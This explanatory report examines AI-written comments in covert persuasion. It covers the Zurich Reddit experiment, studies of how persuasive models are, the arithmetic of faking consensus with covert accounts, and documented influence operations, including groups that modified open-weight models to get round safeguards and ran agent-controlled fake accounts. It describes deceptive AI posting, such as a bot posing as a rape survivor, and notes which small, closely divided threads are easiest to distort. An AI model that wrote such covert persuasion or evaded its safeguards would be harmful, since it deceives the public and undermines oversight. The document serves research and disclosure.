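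Some readers may have been suspicious without saying so. A reader who thinks a comment sounds artificial can ignore it, and calling a stranger a bot may seem rude on a forum with strict civility rules. Each thread usually contained only one of the team's comments, so readers had little chance to notice several accounts with the same habits. A campaign that posted many comments in a single thread would be more likely to be detected.

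A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward. Heise's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* reports that the disclosure to users mentioned only 13 of the 34 accounts, and the other 21 may be those that Reddit had already caught. Reddit did not explain how it identified them, so it may have relied on the accounts' behavior rather than their writing. The abstract's warning that AI-powered accounts "could seamlessly blend into online communities" applies better to the forum's readers than to Reddit's own systems.

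### The dispute over consent

The researchers wrote to the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators told the community about it on 26 April. They objected that the team had broken rules against bots and undisclosed AI, profiled users without permission, and manipulated people who had not agreed to take part. They also said the team had switched to personalised arguments without a new ethics review. They filed a complaint with the university and asked for a public apology and for the results to stay unpublished.

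The moderators did not oppose all research. One told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*) that they gladly help researchers who approach them first. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on users.

The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules and apologised, but they defended the study. They argued that telling users AI had written the comments would have made the experiment impossible, and that the posters had asked for arguments against their views. They added that anyone could already use the same models for worse purposes. In a reply quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, they called the study "controlled" and "low-risk" and said its potential benefits substantially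 outweighed its risks.

The researchers had a point about realism, because tests on downloaded discussions can't show how a poster responds in a live thread, and people who know they are talking to a machine may behave differently. This argument justifies hiding that AI wrote the comments, but not posing as a rape survivor, which none of the three conditions required. The team could also have asked the moderators for permission without warning individual posters, although the moderators might well have refused.

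The safeguards were weaker than the researchers suggested. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the researchers maintained that no comment advocated harmful positions, but The Decoder reports that one account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* shows that the instructions for the profiling model falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent".

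Outside experts were mostly harsh. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum, which depends on people trusting that they are arguing with other people. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a research ethics commission in the Swiss canton of Vaud, also attacked the science. "Bad science is bad ethics," he said in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. His criticism matters for the researchers' defence because weaker results do less to justify the experiment.

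### The university, Reddit and the aftermath

According to the abstract, the University of Zurich's ethics committee approved the study. The university, however, says that the committee reviewed a project of four studies in April 2024 and called this one "exceptionally challenging". The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding, and the researchers did not fully comply with the rules.

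When the moderators complained, the university at first largely defended the work. It gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but called the risks minimal and the insights important, and said that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. It later told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that the researchers were responsible. It also promised stricter reviews and consultation with online communities before future experiments.

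Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the team's conduct "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers. It has also increased its efforts to verify that users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025).

The researchers then issued a "full and deeply felt apology" and decided not to publish, which the university says was their own choice. Swissinfo later reported that the content of Reddit's demands was still unknown. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation, partly because it was unclear whether to investigate the university or the individuals. More than a year after the disclosure, Jaidka and Ahmed still had to cite the abstract's authors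 as anonymous.

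## Can model-written comments change what people think?

A comment can influence readers by making an argument they find convincing, or by adding to the impression that many people hold a view, which some readers will take as a reason to hold it too. The Zurich experiment tested only arguments, but astroturfing also relies on apparent consensus.

Researchers know much more about the effect of a model's arguments than about the effect of making it look as if many people agree. In large experiments, people who read a model's message or talk with a model move towards its position by several points on a 100-point scale. Far fewer experiments test apparent consensus, and the best evidence on it concerns votes and engagement, not opinions.

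### One message

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested something similar to coming across a long comment. In spring 2024 they asked 25,982 American adults how much they agreed with a position on one of ten policy issues. Some answered straight away, while others first read a message of 150 to 250 words arguing for the position, written by human researchers or by one of 24 language models.

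A message from a model of average size raised agreement by 5.8 percentage points. If average agreement were 50 out of 100 without a message, it would be about 56 with one. This increase could come from everyone moving slightly or from a few people moving a lot, so it doesn't mean that 6% of readers changed sides. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains shrank quickly as size increased. The researchers measured size by the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Their main estimate implies that each doubling of this number adds about 0.9 points. A curve that fits the data better flattens even sooner. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, leading commercial models at the time, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

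One possible reason is that a short message is easy to write well enough. The researchers scored each message on whether it was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. This score predicted persuasiveness, while length, emotional language and moral language did not. The leading models already had full marks. The analysis was exploratory, so these results are only suggestive. Still, an operator who uses a small open-weight model to avoid a company's monitoring may lose little persuasive power in a one-off comment.

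Models also persuaded about as well as people in the wider literature up to 2025. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between models and people was a negligible 0.02 standard deviations. But results varied between comparisons far more than chance would explain, and five of the 12 used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are now very old. Matching people would be enough for astroturfing anyway, because the main attraction of a model is that its comments are cheap.

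### From a message to a conversation

A commenter who gets a reply can answer it, and a model can keep answering for as long as the other person does. To find out how much this adds, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had British adults discuss political issues with 19 different models. The study drew on 76,977 responses and covered 707 issues. Conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Some participants instead read a single 200-word message, and Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two formats for two models:

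| Model | Shift after one message | Shift after a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 points | 9.0 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 points | 10.5 points |

A conversation clearly worked better, but the single message had about two thirds of the effect and takes only about a minute to read. An operation that posts one comment and never replies could therefore still get most of the effect, at least with readers who pay attention.

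The evidence that conversation makes messages more persuasive is mixed. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British study probably provides better evidence, because it was large enough to reliably detect a three-point difference.

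Chatbots can also change opinions about candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect at around two to three points on a 100-point scale. The chatbots worked best on people who opposed the candidate. Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025), and opposition supporters in similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved by up to ten.

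Vargiu and Nai compare these results with political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is useful but rough, because a four-point shift in preference could change far fewer than 4% of votes. For example, someone who moves from 20 to 24 on a scale of support for Harris is still a Trump voter.

### Facts, length and personal details

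In the British conversations, models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of information. The researchers gave each model one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Instructing the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in the persuasive effect.

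When researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to persuade people with information, the share of its claims rated accurate in fact-checking fell from 78% to 62%. But the errors don't seem to be why people were persuaded. In a separate test, explicitly telling a model to use fabricated information made it less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. Models seem to make more mistakes when they make more claims, and people seem to respond to the number of claims whether or not they are true.

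If a model's advantage comes largely from writing at length, a short comment should remove much of it, and there is good evidence that it does. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with elite debaters, who had weeks to prepare and could earn cash bonuses. The models were more persuasive by 4.6 points. But they wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

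The researchers then limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than skilled, motivated debaters who had practised against them. Both the models and the debaters still moved opinions by nearly ten points, so short replies can be persuasive.

Comments on social platforms are usually closer to 54 words than to 294. A commenting operation therefore probably gains more from the number of comments it can write than from their quality. Most commenters are also much less skilled than elite debaters, so a model might still outdo the average person in a thread.

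Personal details about the reader seem to matter less, although one well-known experiment suggests otherwise. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) randomly paired 900 Americans with either another person or GPT-4 for a ten-minute debate and told each participant which side to argue. In some debates, they gave the opponent the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

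When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than with an ordinary human opponent. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an 81% increase turns odds of 1 to 1 into 1.81 to 1. The researchers translate this as GPT-4 being more persuasive in 64% of cases (1.81 divided by 2.81), excluding ties. Without the personal details, the increase in odds was 22%, too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size.

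The 81% figure does not mean that 81% of people changed their minds. The average advantage was about a third of a point on the five-point scale that participants used. The 81% estimate is also uncertain, as the data are compatible with anything from 26% to 161%. In all the other conditions, participants tended to become more committed to the side they had been told to argue, so GPT-4 was outperforming opponents who generally persuaded nobody.

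The much larger British study tested three ways of personalising arguments, including training a model on data about the participants, and found an average gain of only 0.4 points. This result and the negligible gain in the Zurich experiment suggest that Salvi and colleagues' result overstates how much basic personal details usually add to persuasion.

### How long opinions stay changed

Most of the persuasive effect fades, but not immediately. About a third of it remained after a month in Lin and colleagues' US experiment, and between 36% and 42% remained in the British study with GPT-4o.

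Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the 2026 study's participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

The remaining 1.9 points are small, but they suggest that at least some people really changed their minds. An old objection to survey experiments is that participants may guess what the researchers want and give agreeable answers. They might do this straight after a conversation, but they are much less likely to keep doing it months later.

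A campaign can also repeat its message, which these experiments did not test. Thirty comments over a month might renew an effect that would otherwise fade, but they might equally bore readers or make them suspicious. In Kalla's eight-week experiment, a chatbot's covert arguments barely moved its users' views, which is a reason to doubt that repetition has much effect.

### Why a comment thread is different

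People in these experiments were paid for their attention, whereas someone scrolling through a thread can skip any comment after a few words, and many people never open the comments. Suppose a post reaches 10,000 people and 500 of them read a particular comment carefully. If it moves those readers by six points, the average shift across everyone the post reached is 0.3 points. If the effect fades at the rate seen in the British conversations, little more than 0.1 points remains after a month.

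Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) argue that reach may matter more than persuasiveness, because the number of people who see a piece of online content varies far more than its power to persuade each of them. They add that their participants talked for a median of 14 minutes, and that conversations this long would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

Participants in the experiments also heard only one side, usually in private, before reporting their opinions. In a thread, the next comment may point out that a statistic is invented, and a rival campaign may be using the same models. Vargiu and Nai note that real political environments are full of competing messages and that people can avoid sources they dislike. Rebuttals should reduce an argument's average effect, but they may not cancel it, since many readers will see only the argument or only the rebuttal.

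Model-written comments could be more persuasive than the chatbot experiments suggest. People may be less guarded when an apparent neighbour mentions a view in passing than when a chatbot sets out to persuade them. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to change their minds, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). A thread can also make a view look popular, which a private conversation with one chatbot can't do.

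### Twenty accounts in a thread of sixty

Suppose a local newspaper posts a story about a plan to close a street to cars, and 40 residents comment. Sixteen support the plan and 24 oppose it. The council's contractor then has 20 covert accounts post short supportive comments. The thread now looks like this:

| | Support the plan | Oppose the plan | Share in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents only | 16 | 24 | 40% |
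| With 20 covert accounts | 36 | 24 | 60% |

The apparent majority has reversed, although no resident has changed their mind. The 20 comments don't need good arguments either. Each could just say "About time", as long as each seems to come from a different person.

Even readers who only skim the comments can see the change. A reader who sees five comments picked at random from the residents' thread has a 31% chance of finding more support than opposition. Adding the covert accounts raises that chance to 69%.

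The number of accounts needed to reverse the majority depends on the gap between the two sides, not on the size of the audience. Here the gap is eight comments, so nine accounts would be enough whether 500 people read the thread or 50,000. In a thread with 4,000 real comments and the same split, it would take 801 accounts. Small, closely divided discussions are the easiest to distort, so a local Facebook group is a better target than a celebrity's page.

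This arithmetic only describes how public opinion appears. To change readers' minds, the operator also needs them to treat comments as a guide to what other people think, and to care what those people think.

### Do readers follow an apparent majority?

In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly gave some new comments on a news-sharing site one false upvote. The next person to see one of these comments was 32% more likely to vote it up, and the comments' final scores were 25% higher on average than those of untouched comments. False downvotes had no such lasting effect, because other users tended to correct them.

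The users didn't know about the experiment, and random assignment rules out that the favoured comments were simply better. But Muchnik and colleagues measured votes on comments, and someone can upvote a popular comment without changing their view of its subject. Their result therefore supports the idea that a small early push can grow into visible popularity, but it provides little evidence about beliefs.

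*The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) used a setting closer to a political thread, showing people social media posts about racial justice with either supportive or opposing comments. Opposing comments seemed to make people's attitudes more negative, mainly towards Black Lives Matter, but the estimates were too imprecise to be sure. Supportive comments had little effect. Readers noticed which side the comments took, and those who saw supportive ones were more likely to name progressives as the group commenting.

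That last result suggests a limit on astroturfing. Readers may treat a one-sided thread as evidence of who comments on such posts rather than of what the public thinks. A resident who sees 36 comments supporting the street closure might conclude that the thread attracted cyclists.

On factual questions, people seem to use agreement as evidence. In the experiment in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants received advice from a panel of AI systems and relied more on the majority's answer when more of the panel agreed. Some said they were conforming, while others said they took the majority's answer as a sign of the right one.

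Treating agreement among commenters as evidence is sensible if they are independent, because several people who reach the same answer separately are less likely to be wrong. Twenty accounts run by one operator add only one opinion. Astroturfing exploits a habit that usually serves people well, so telling readers to ignore what others think would also deprive them of useful evidence.

### Engagement and infiltration

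Comments can also promote a view by drawing attention to a post. On Weibo, a large Chinese microblogging platform, a language model called CommentRobot automatically comments on users' posts. *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?* (Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov, 2026) found that posts with its comments received significantly more likes and comments. An online experiment confirmed the result, which helps rule out the possibility that the bot simply picked posts that would have done well anyway. The bot did not lead people to post more overall, according to INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025).

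This is some of the best evidence that a model's comments can attract responses from real people, which is what the Mother-Child network was trying to do. But Weibo owns CommentRobot, and the bot doesn't pose as a citizen. Gao and colleagues attribute the extra engagement partly to its identity as a bot, perhaps because users found it novel or amusing. A covert account would lack that appeal. The study measured engagement rather than opinion, and a post can attract many comments because people disagree with it.

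Ethical limits make it hard to test covert networks on real users, so some researchers use simulations instead. In *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*, Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019) of Indiana University built a model of a social network. Each simulated user has a short feed of messages from the accounts they follow. At each step, a user posts something new or reshares a message from their feed, and more appealing messages are more likely to be reshared. Messages from people are as appealing as they are valuable, but messages from bots can be appealing despite having no value.

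The researchers varied how many people followed the bots, how appealing the bots' messages were, and whether the bots sought out followers who were influential themselves. Gaining followers, which the researchers call infiltration, did the most damage. Once people followed about 1% of the bots, the average quality of messages in the network dropped abruptly, and beyond that point the appeal of the bots' messages made little difference.

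Targeting influential users added little to the harm bots did and sometimes reduced it. When many people followed bots, concentrating on the most popular users filled those users' feeds with worthless messages but left many ordinary users alone, so spreading the bots' followers across the network did more harm.

In the simulation, a bot that no human follows has no effect, which fits the experience of operations whose accounts end up talking mainly to one another. The results also suggest that an operation should patiently build a following before working on eloquence. However, the simulation contains no language models and no human participants. It measures the quality of what people see, not what they believe, and the researchers assumed that everything a bot posts is worthless. It therefore can't show what happens when covert accounts post accurate, well-written comments.

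The simulation reproduced some real patterns in data from Twitter and Facebook, such as false stories spreading as widely as true ones. This is mild support for the simulation, because the researchers could reproduce quite different patterns by changing its settings.

### Does it matter that the accounts are hidden?

Covert accounts on a live platform are rare in this research. The Zurich team used them, and Muchnik and colleagues used false votes. The other experiments took place in surveys or private chats, or used a bot that people could recognise:

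| Study | What people encountered | Did the researchers or platform hide the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | a timed debate | yes, until the debate was over |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | a private text conversation | yes |
| Lin and colleagues | a private text conversation | no |
| *More Isn't Always Better* | advice from an AI panel | no |
| Gao and colleagues | comments on Weibo posts | no |

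Hiding that an AI wrote an argument may not make the argument much more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Participants in Salvi and colleagues' debates recognised GPT-4 about three times out of four, and those who thought they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's position. This belief may not have caused the shift, since participants might have guessed "AI" because the arguments were good.

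Hiding that comments are AI-written should matter much more when they create apparent consensus than when they offer evidence. A statistic is just as relevant with a label, but readers of a labeled street-closure thread would know that the 20 extra supporters aren't residents. People seem to discount views they attribute to a machine. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes an experiment in which people interacted with a mixture of humans and AI agents. Participants resisted adopting expressions from partners they judged to be AI, although pressure to conform to the group counteracted this resistance. The resistance also weakened as people spent more time with the agents.

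## Which political operations have been documented?

Most public evidence about political operations comes from companies that caught operators using their products. OpenAI can read what people typed into ChatGPT, including plans and reports that never appeared in public, but it has to search the internet to find where they posted ChatGPT's output. Meta and X can see how accounts behave, but they often can't tell whether a language model wrote a comment. Journalists and academic researchers depend on officials, leaks and public posts.

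Investigators can usually identify the country an operation came from with more confidence than who ordered it. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia or China, so operators there hide their location with VPNs. Many still write their instructions in Russian or Chinese, and some work office hours in their own time zone. These habits are decent evidence of the country, but attributing an operation to that country's government requires further evidence, such as a link to a known agency, which few of the published cases have.

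### The first disclosures

OpenAI made its first detailed disclosures on 30 May 2024, in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*. It had closed accounts belonging to five operations, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. It found that its models had not significantly increased the operations' audiences, and it placed none of the five above Category Two of the Breakout Scale.

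The Israeli operation used AI to write and edit articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook and X, and to invent personas with biographies, according to Michigan Public (2024). Some of its activity concerned elections in India. None of the five operations relied on AI alone. Nimmo, who had by then joined OpenAI, said the operators were mixing human and machine-written material, and that AI did not solve their main problem of reaching people in a credible way.

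A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described an operation from China that attacked a Taiwanese video game about resisting the Chinese Communist Party. The operators used ChatGPT to write dozens of critical comments about the game, and then an article claiming that the game had received widespread backlash.

The same report describes a domestic case in which a marketing company in the Philippines used ChatGPT to write large numbers of short comments for TikTok and Facebook. The comments praised President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. and attacked his vice president and rival, Sara Duterte. Domestic political operators can use the same method as foreign governments, and they already know the language and local political disputes.

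### China's "cyber special operations"

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help with a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The user wanted to post and amplify negative comments about her, accuse her of far-right leanings, and email complaints to Japanese politicians under the names of invented foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

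OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) links a ChatGPT account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. This attribution is stronger than most because it identifies a branch of the state, not just a country. The user called the work "cyber special operations" and regularly had ChatGPT edit reports on it. ChatGPT mostly helped with the paperwork, and the posts OpenAI found online did not appear to come from its models.

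According to one report, the operation had 300 operators in the user's province alone, and other reports mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. The operators used thousands of accounts and more than 100 tactics. One tactic was to flood conversations critical of the Communist Party with supportive or irrelevant comments. Another was to provoke a dissident into arguing back and then file thousands of complaints about his replies, so that X's automated systems would restrict his account. The user also claimed that teams in the province had experimented with two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

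Someone reporting to a superior has reason to exaggerate. But OpenAI could check parts of the story against public posts, and those parts held up fairly well:

- The status report named a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found it in small quantities on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October 2025, next to memes about Takaichi.
- The user described a website that published personal information about dissidents under the title "pro-Japan exhibition hall". A site with that title existed, and OpenAI had already connected it to a known Chinese operation in 2024.
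- The user said that operators had spread a fake obituary and gravestone photos of the dissident Jie Lijian. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such a hoax in 2023.

These matches show that the user knew about real operations. They don't prove that the user's unit carried out all of them, since some had already been in the news.

The campaign against Takaichi reached almost nobody. None of its YouTube videos had more than four views by late November, and its most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. In a different update, the user recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts (less than 0.3%) received more than 300 shares or comments.

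These figures describe attempts to influence the public, but much of the work aimed to intimidate individuals, and a hostile comment may do that even if its target is the only reader. The user claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up after harassment, and described operators who posed as US immigration officials to warn one critic. OpenAI could not verify this.

### Rybar and the International Burke Institute

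In other cases ChatGPT wrote the comments themselves. The February report describes a group of users linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user asked in Russian for batches of short comments in English. Accounts on X and Telegram with no declared connection to Rybar then posted many of the comments word for word. For example, when an outlet linked to Rybar published an article accusing Germany of building an influence network in Moldova, the user asked for a set of comments about the article. Three Telegram channels each posted one of these comments with a link.

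OpenAI traced one batch of seven tweets that came from a single prompt, six of which appeared on X under different accounts. The most successful had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful had 57 views and came from an account with 827. This is only one batch, but small variations in wording can hardly explain such a large difference.

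There is good evidence that the writer worked with Rybar. It is less clear who ran the accounts that posted the comments, because OpenAI could not establish how the text got from ChatGPT to those accounts, and the accounts also published other material. OpenAI called the operation "Fish Food" and rated it at the top of Category Three. The content had spread widely across social media, but OpenAI saw no mainstream news outlet pick it up.

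The International Burke Institute, the fabricated think tank that Meta also investigated, started without such an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) traces its promotion to ChatGPT users who very likely worked in Russia. They had the model write posts for X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, and told it to remove any hint that the writer was Russian. Some posts came from accounts in the institute's name, and others from accounts that appeared to belong to members of the public but did little except share its articles.

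The operators also used ChatGPT to answer real Substack users on a range of topics. These replies came from the institute's own account and usually asked the person to follow it, so their main purpose was apparently to recruit followers.

ChatGPT did not write the articles that the comments promoted. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere online, sometimes crediting the wrong author. They attributed one article about migration to an Australian professor of food science. The website's own reports criticised France, Germany and the European Union, and its "sovereignty index" presented Russia favourably.

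The institute's accounts had few subscribers, but Telegram channels that the same operators helped to run typically had 10,000 to 20,000. OpenAI therefore put the operation at the lower end of Category Three. OpenAI did not name a Russian agency or company. It also found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators.

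### Chinese comments about American data centres

In June 2026, OpenAI exposed two Chinese operations that joined arguments Americans were already having. One group, which OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon", wrote about electricity bills. The other, which it called "Tech and Tariffs", used comments and cartoons to accuse the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology. Its operators specified that the cartoons should show President Trump and leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping.

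"Data Center Bandwagon" has the more specific attribution, to a probable contractor for Chinese provincial governments. The people behind "Tech and Tariffs" wrote like members of China's public security system, for example by asking for risk assessments of protests and police incidents, but OpenAI could not say which institution they belonged to. One of them called his or her accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters.

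OpenAI was also a target. From late 2025, a set of X accounts posted variations on a false claim that ChatGPT had exposed their personal data. None of these posts appeared to contain text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI connected the accounts to "Tech and Tariffs" because they amplified its posts and accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours. This is reasonable evidence of coordination, but much weaker than finding the text in someone's ChatGPT history.

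OpenAI needs data centres, so it benefits if people associate opposition to them with China. Its evidence supports the narrower conclusion stated in its report, that the operators tried to exploit existing concerns. The report found no meaningful spread beyond the operators' own activity. Someone who opposes a data centre because of their electricity bill is no less sincere because a contractor in China posted the same argument.

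In August 2026, X reported about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which only about 200 had posted about data centres. This suggests that data centres were a minor subject for Chinese operators on X. The figures don't show how many people saw the posts, or how many of the posts a language model wrote.

### Fake journalists and a research centre with real staff

The political operations with the widest reach placed stories in established news outlets. One example from OpenAI's February report is "No Bell", an operation in Africa that praised Russia and criticised Western countries. The user, probably in Russia, had ChatGPT write social media posts and long articles. News websites in several African countries published many of the articles under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but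 no credible evidence that he exists. His photograph matched the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

Only one of "No Bell"'s Facebook Pages had much of a following, about 3,000 people, but the articles put the operation at the low end of Category Four, where mainstream media amplify the content.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described two more elaborate cases. It named the Russian one "Dark Clark" after "Mia Clark", a persona that Russians apparently used to control the Social Research Center. The centre presented itself as a research platform about Latin America's Indian diaspora. It employed real people in the region, who apparently did their research in good faith, unaware that they were working for Russians, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

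The operation mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, but also to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Some of its claims spread far enough that officials publicly denied them. OpenAI rated it Category Five, the first operation it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

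ChatGPT had a limited role in the operation. The operators used it mostly to write reports for an unknown superior, and also to produce some fake leaked documents. Much of what the centre published was apparently original work by its employees. The high rating applies to the whole operation, so it doesn't measure how much ChatGPT contributed to its effectiveness.

The other case, "Bogus Bylines", came from Iran and used seven invented Western journalists. The operators had ChatGPT edit articles and pitch them to editors, and real outlets published nearly 100 of them, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the number of posts rose after the United States and Iran went to war in 2026.

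The Iranian operators also posted AI-written comments on social media in bulk. These comments seem to have attracted little attention, although the same operators had placed articles in about a dozen outlets. OpenAI compared the campaigns in the Russian and Iranian operators' reports and found that those that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

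The operations that OpenAI exposed in 2026 differ most in what they used ChatGPT for and in how far their content spread:

| Operation | Likely source | Main use of ChatGPT | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cyber special operations" | person associated with Chinese law enforcement | editing status reports | fewer than 150 of 50,000 posts passed 300 shares or comments, by the user's count |
| "Fish Food" | users linked to Rybar, some probably in Russia | posts and batches of comments | top of Category Three |
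| "No Bell" | Russia | articles and posts | low end of Category Four |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" | contractor for Chinese provincial governments | comments and images | little authentic engagement |
| "Tech and Tariffs" | China, institution unknown | comments and cartoons | Category One |
| International Burke Institute | Russia, institution unknown | promotional posts and replies | low end of Category Three |
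| "Dark Clark" | Russia, superior unknown | internal reports | Category Five |
| "Bogus Bylines" | Iran | editing and pitching articles, mass comments | nearly 100 published articles, little attention to comments |

### Accounts that AI agents ran

People controlled the accounts in all the operations in the table. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel had instead given AI agents control of thousands of fake accounts.

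The groups downloaded Chinese open-weight models and modified them to get around safeguards, according to The Jerusalem Post's account of the investigation (2026). Hundreds of agents then opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and posted false information about politics and current events. US officials told the Times that this was one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign, from creating the accounts to coordinating the message. The Iranian network posed as American citizens, according to the Israeli news site Walla's *צבא הבוטים החדש* (2026).

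US intelligence agencies and cybersecurity experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran, and to two private companies in Israel. The claims about China and Iran rest heavily on US officials, who may well be right, but the US was at war with Iran that year. OpenAI's best cases are easier to check, because the company can match a user's text to a public post and reproduce both.

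An Israeli campaign is the best documented of the agent campaigns because the company behind it, IntelEye, confirmed much of the story. IntelEye is a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of NSO Group, which makes the Pegasus spyware. Its agents used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to post about Israel's coming election, sometimes supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and sometimes opposing him.

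Maor Sellek, one of IntelEye's founders, told the Times that the company had bought 10,000 social media accounts and let agents control them. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents left comments on posts to increase engagement, and Sellek said they were not very successful.

Sellek said that "IntelEye does not operate influence campaigns" and described the work as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. The posts on both sides of the Netanyahu question fit that explanation, since a paying client would normally want one side to win. But a company might also post on both sides to demonstrate its product, or to build up accounts with varied opinions that it could offer to different clients later.

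Even if Sellek is right about the purpose, the agents commented on real posts during an election debate, and readers had no way of knowing that agents wrote the comments. The Zurich researchers who experimented on Reddit also said they were studying a danger, and they too tested it on people who had not agreed to take part. IntelEye's accounts were inauthentic whatever the company intended, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it was trying to shape opinion.

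The investigation is the strongest evidence so far that agents have moved from experiments into political use, but it shows much less about how well they work. Sellek is the only person close to one of the campaigns who has described a result, and he had reason to play down its success. Thousands of accounts is also a modest number compared with the 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts that X counted, most of which may not have needed agents.

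Kyle Crichton, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the Times that campaigns led by agents would probably become more common. He thought their advantage lay partly in scale and partly in their ability to look more like human users.

### Doppelganger and Meta's three trends

In its August 2026 report, Meta called AI-generated content "a near-standard component" of many of the threats it tracks, including influence operations, but said that people, organisations and technical problems still limited full automation. It also said some operators had built AI into systems that could produce, adapt and distribute content with very little human involvement. The "Mother-Child" network is an example of that kind of automation.

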